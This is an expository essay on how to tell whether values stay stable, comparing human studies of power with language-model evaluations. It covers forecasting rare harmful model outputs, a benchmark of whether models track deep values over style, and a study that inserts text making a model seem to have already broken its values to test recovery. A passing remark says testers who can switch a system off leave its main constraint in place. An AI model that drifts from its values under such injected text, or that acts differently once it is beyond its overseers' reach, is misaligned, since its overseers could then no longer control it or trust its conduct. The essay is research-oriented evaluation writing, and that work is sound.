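Two hypothetical women, Ruth and Dora, both rate helpfulness 7 out of 7 every year for 12 years. Ruth would help anyone. Dora helps only people she might meet again, but in her small town that includes everyone. She has never had a chance to notice this condition, so her answers are sincere. By every measure in the Dutch studies, their helpfulness is equally stable.

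Asking Dora's friends wouldn't reveal the difference, because they know her from the same town. Asking her what she would do in a strange city might not help either, since she would imagine herself being as helpful there as she believes she is. A researcher has to observe both women with people they will never see again. Ideally, the researcher would first ask each woman to predict how often she will help. If Dora expects to help nine strangers in ten and helps four, the gap measures how wrong she was about her own caring. Most of the Swiss leaders in the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues showed this kind of gap when they broke a standard they had endorsed.

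The meaning of an answer can also change. After Dora becomes chair of the traders' association, she may count finding her cousin a stall as being helpful. Her rating is still 7, but she now applies the word to favoritism. Smallenbroek and Stanciu tested statistically whether the answers in their longer scales were related to one another in the same way in every survey, and found that they were. Such a test could detect that ratings of "helpful" no longer correlate with ratings of "loving" and "sincere and truthful", but it could easily miss a change in which Dora reinterprets all three words to suit her new position.

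### What each design can identify

Other designs get closer to conduct, but each has its own weakness.

| Design | What it can identify | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaires repeated for years** | Changes in stated priorities and in the order of people | Meanings shift, and events don't happen to people at random |
| **Random assignment in a laboratory** | The average effect of a little power | The stakes are small and the power is brief |
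| **Natural experiment, such as an office filled by lot** | The effect of real power on those who wanted it | Selection of who stands for office |
| **Field test with real stakes** | What people do when they don't know anyone is studying them | Researchers usually see each person once and may misread the act |
| **Power varied at several levels** | A slope within the range tested | The slope may change outside that range |

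Random assignment solves the problem of selection, but a student who controls someone else's points for an hour expects to lose that power afterward, and her friends will never hear how she used it.

A natural experiment could last much longer. Suppose the traders' association chooses its chair each year by drawing a name from a list of volunteers. The winners and losers are similar on average, so a later difference between them is an effect of holding office. Researchers could send actors to both groups' shops, before the draw and five years after it, to act as customers who seem unable to count their change. One town would produce only 20 winners in 20 years, so the study would need many towns. Elections offer a similar comparison between candidates who barely won and those who barely lost.

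The result would apply to volunteers, who may differ from everyone else. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees before and nine months into their training. Its results suggested that people who already rate a value highly are the ones who develop it further when their surroundings encourage it. If so, the same office might make a domineering volunteer more domineering and have little effect on someone who never wanted the office. Office also brings money, flattery and long hours, so comparing winners with losers measures the combined effect of everything that comes with it.

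People behave naturally in field tests such as the lost wallet study, but each clerk is tested only once. A researcher who wants to know how people rank against one another, or how one person changes, has to test the same clerks repeatedly without making them suspicious.

The most informative laboratory design would vary power over many levels. Bendahan and colleagues tested two levels of each kind of power, which is enough to show the direction of the effect but not whether it speeds up, levels off or jumps as power increases, because curves of many shapes can pass through the same two points.

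### Why a slope doesn't settle what happens far away

Suppose researchers test more levels by giving leaders 1, 3, 9 or 27 followers, and find that the leaders share about 40, 37, 34 and 31 coins out of 100. Each tripling of followers seems to reduce the amount shared by 3 coins. If this pattern continues, a leader of about 2.3 million people will share nothing.

Another rule fits nearly as well. Let *k* be the number of times the followers have tripled, and suppose that a leader shares

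20 + 20 × 0.85*ᵏ*.

This predicts 40, 37, 34.5 and 32.3, all within 1.3 coins of the straight line. But under this rule a leader will share more than 20 coins however many followers she has. If individual leaders vary with a standard deviation of 15 coins, the researchers would need about a thousand leaders with 27 followers to tell the two predictions apart reliably. A third rule might match either of them until nobody can remove the leader, and then drop to zero. The researchers couldn't rule that out by testing only leaders who can still lose their position, however many they tested.

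*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proves more generally that inferences depend more on the choice of model the farther they are from the data. It warns that conclusions from models that fit the data well can rest on "speculation hidden in convenient modeling assumptions". In the example, the assumption is that sharing keeps changing in the same way beyond 27 followers, and the measurements don't support it.

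More money would extend the range, but researchers still couldn't observe what a person does when nobody can stop her, because their ability to end the experiment gives them power over everyone in it. The skeptic in the earlier debate about AI risk made the same point about AI systems, arguing that testers who can switch a system off have left its most important constraint in place.

It is easier to forecast rare failures in familiar situations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of *n* cases crosses a harmful threshold *τ*:

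1 − *F*(*τ*)*ⁿ*,

where *F*(*τ*) is the chance that a single case stays on the safe side. If an official's decisions are safe 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of at least one harmful decision is about 10 percent in 100 decisions and 95 percent in 3,000. To test the method on language models, the researchers took 7,725 versions of 309 questions, estimated the risk from 30 percent of them, and predicted the risk in the rest quite accurately.

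Forecasters can also estimate how bad the worst case will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result in up to 90,000. A method that focuses on the most extreme results in the sample had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a method that fits one standard curve to all the results. Even the better forecasts were therefore often several times too high or too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a model so that its worst case becomes easier to forecast from a few new tasks.

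These methods work because the later cases come from the same source as the sample. The traders can use them to estimate how often a shopkeeper with one shop will cheat in the next 10,000 sales, given a good record of the last 500. Owning every shop in the valley changes every sale at once, so it isn't a rare case from the same source.

They also don't replace a deliberate search for failures, which is much easier with an AI than with a person. A tester can offer 10,000 different bribes to fresh copies of a model, none of which has seen the other offers. A woman who has turned down three bribes in a week will suspect that the fourth is a test, and if she accepts the tenth, it may be because the testing wore her down.

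### Separating a value from what usually comes with it

Dora's helpfulness always coincided with a chance of meeting the person again, so nobody could tell which of the two guided her. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step test for language models built around this problem.

1. The researchers pair a deep value with a shallow preference. For example, a user might care about avoiding harm and also like formal language.
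2. They show the model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's past choices between AI assistants. Every time, the user picks the formal assistant that avoids harm over the informal one that is fair. The value and the style predict the choices equally well.
3. They swap the styles. The model must now predict whether the user will pick an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.
4. They count how often the model predicts the choice that matches the deep value. A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the style would score 0, and guessing would give 0.5.

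The deep values were six moral duties, such as correcting past errors, and five of Schwartz's values. The shallow preferences were ones that volunteers had rated as superficial. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models in more than 100,000 trials. The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5, with the best at 0.40 and the worst at 0.23.

More examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. When the deeper value was tradition, the models followed it about half the time, but they did much worse with fidelity and self-improvement.

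The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores for later ones. Today's models are far more capable, but that may not improve their scores, since the larger version of a model scored lower than the smaller one in three of five comparisons.

A low score isn't exactly a mistake, because someone who has always chosen the formal, harmless assistant hasn't revealed which feature she cares about. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the deep value isn't always reasonable. But consistently predicting the surface feature can lead to bad recommendations. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that goes by specialty will recommend family doctors even if they explain nothing.

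The benchmark also has no human score. Volunteers in the checks predicted the expected choice 91 percent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models also did well in a version of the checks that included this information. They did badly when they had to work out the value from the choices alone, and people might too. The first step is therefore to give the original questions to a few hundred people. If they also score 0.30, the models' score is no evidence that people are better at this.

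That would measure how well people read someone else's values. Researchers could test whether people's own values hold up by applying the same design to how they act. A company could hire 300 temporary managers for four weeks to divide a weekly bonus between pairs of workers. For the first three weeks, half of the managers would get a high rating from their workers whenever they divided the money according to hours worked. The other half would get ratings unrelated to how fairly they divided it. In the fourth week, all the managers would get low ratings for dividing the money fairly and high ratings for favoring the louder worker.

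Suppose both groups begin by dividing the money fairly 90 percent of the time, and in the last week the first group falls to 60 percent and the second to 75. The second group's 15-point drop would measure how much the managers' fairness already depended on approval when they arrived. The first group's additional 15-point drop would show how much three weeks of rewarded fairness increased that dependence. Other versions of the experiment could test whether fairness depends on seeing the workers' faces or on the risk that a supervisor checks the books.

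The researchers would have to repay the workers who lost money and keep the managers from guessing the purpose. The experiment would also last only a few weeks, which is short compared with a childhood, so it would be better at uncovering conditions people already have than at explaining where those conditions came from. But it would distinguish Ruth from Dora, whom 12 years of questionnaires could not tell apart.

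### Predicting which values change together

A change in one value can affect others. A trader who becomes more loyal to her family may become less fair to strangers, and someone who measures only her loyalty will miss this. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in language models. They note earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

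Liu and colleagues took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then trained copies of four smaller, openly available models on one value at a time, for 49 of the values, and tested how the training affected all 66. The tests were 11,188 written scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model acted on a value in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training and *a*′ afterwards, its score for that value is

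(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if it rose, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it fell.

For example, suppose a model acts on honesty in 60 percent of cases. If training it on patience raises that rate to 80 percent, the score is 0.5, because half of the gap to 100 percent has closed. If the rate falls to 30 percent instead, the score is −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these scores before training. Comparing the written descriptions of two values was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity while they applied the two values worked much better, at 0.45. Predictions based on similarity could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on patience may affect honesty more than the reverse.

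The same comparison helped to predict robustness. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted text into each copy's conversations that made it look as if the model had already acted against its values, and checked whether it went back to following them. Models were more likely to recover if their six values were similar to one another in the model's internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear effect. The correlation leaves most of the differences in recovery unexplained, and the sets also differed in other ways, but researchers could make this prediction before training and then check it.

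Vecchione and colleagues found that changes in people's values followed Schwartz's circle of ten values, with compatible values tending to rise or fall together. Liu and colleagues found less order in the descriptions of their models' values. But people may answer a questionnaire consistently because the words sound alike. A better test would track behavior, for instance by checking whether traders who start doing more for their relatives also start shortchanging tourists.

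Researchers could also use Liu and colleagues' score to measure people's overall level of good behavior, but it would give little warning of rare disasters. If a trader who was honest in 999 sales out of 1,000 is now honest in 998, her score is about −0.001, although she cheats twice as often. Such a change hardly matters if she sells padlocks, but it would matter a great deal in someone guarding a dam, where a single failure could be disastrous.
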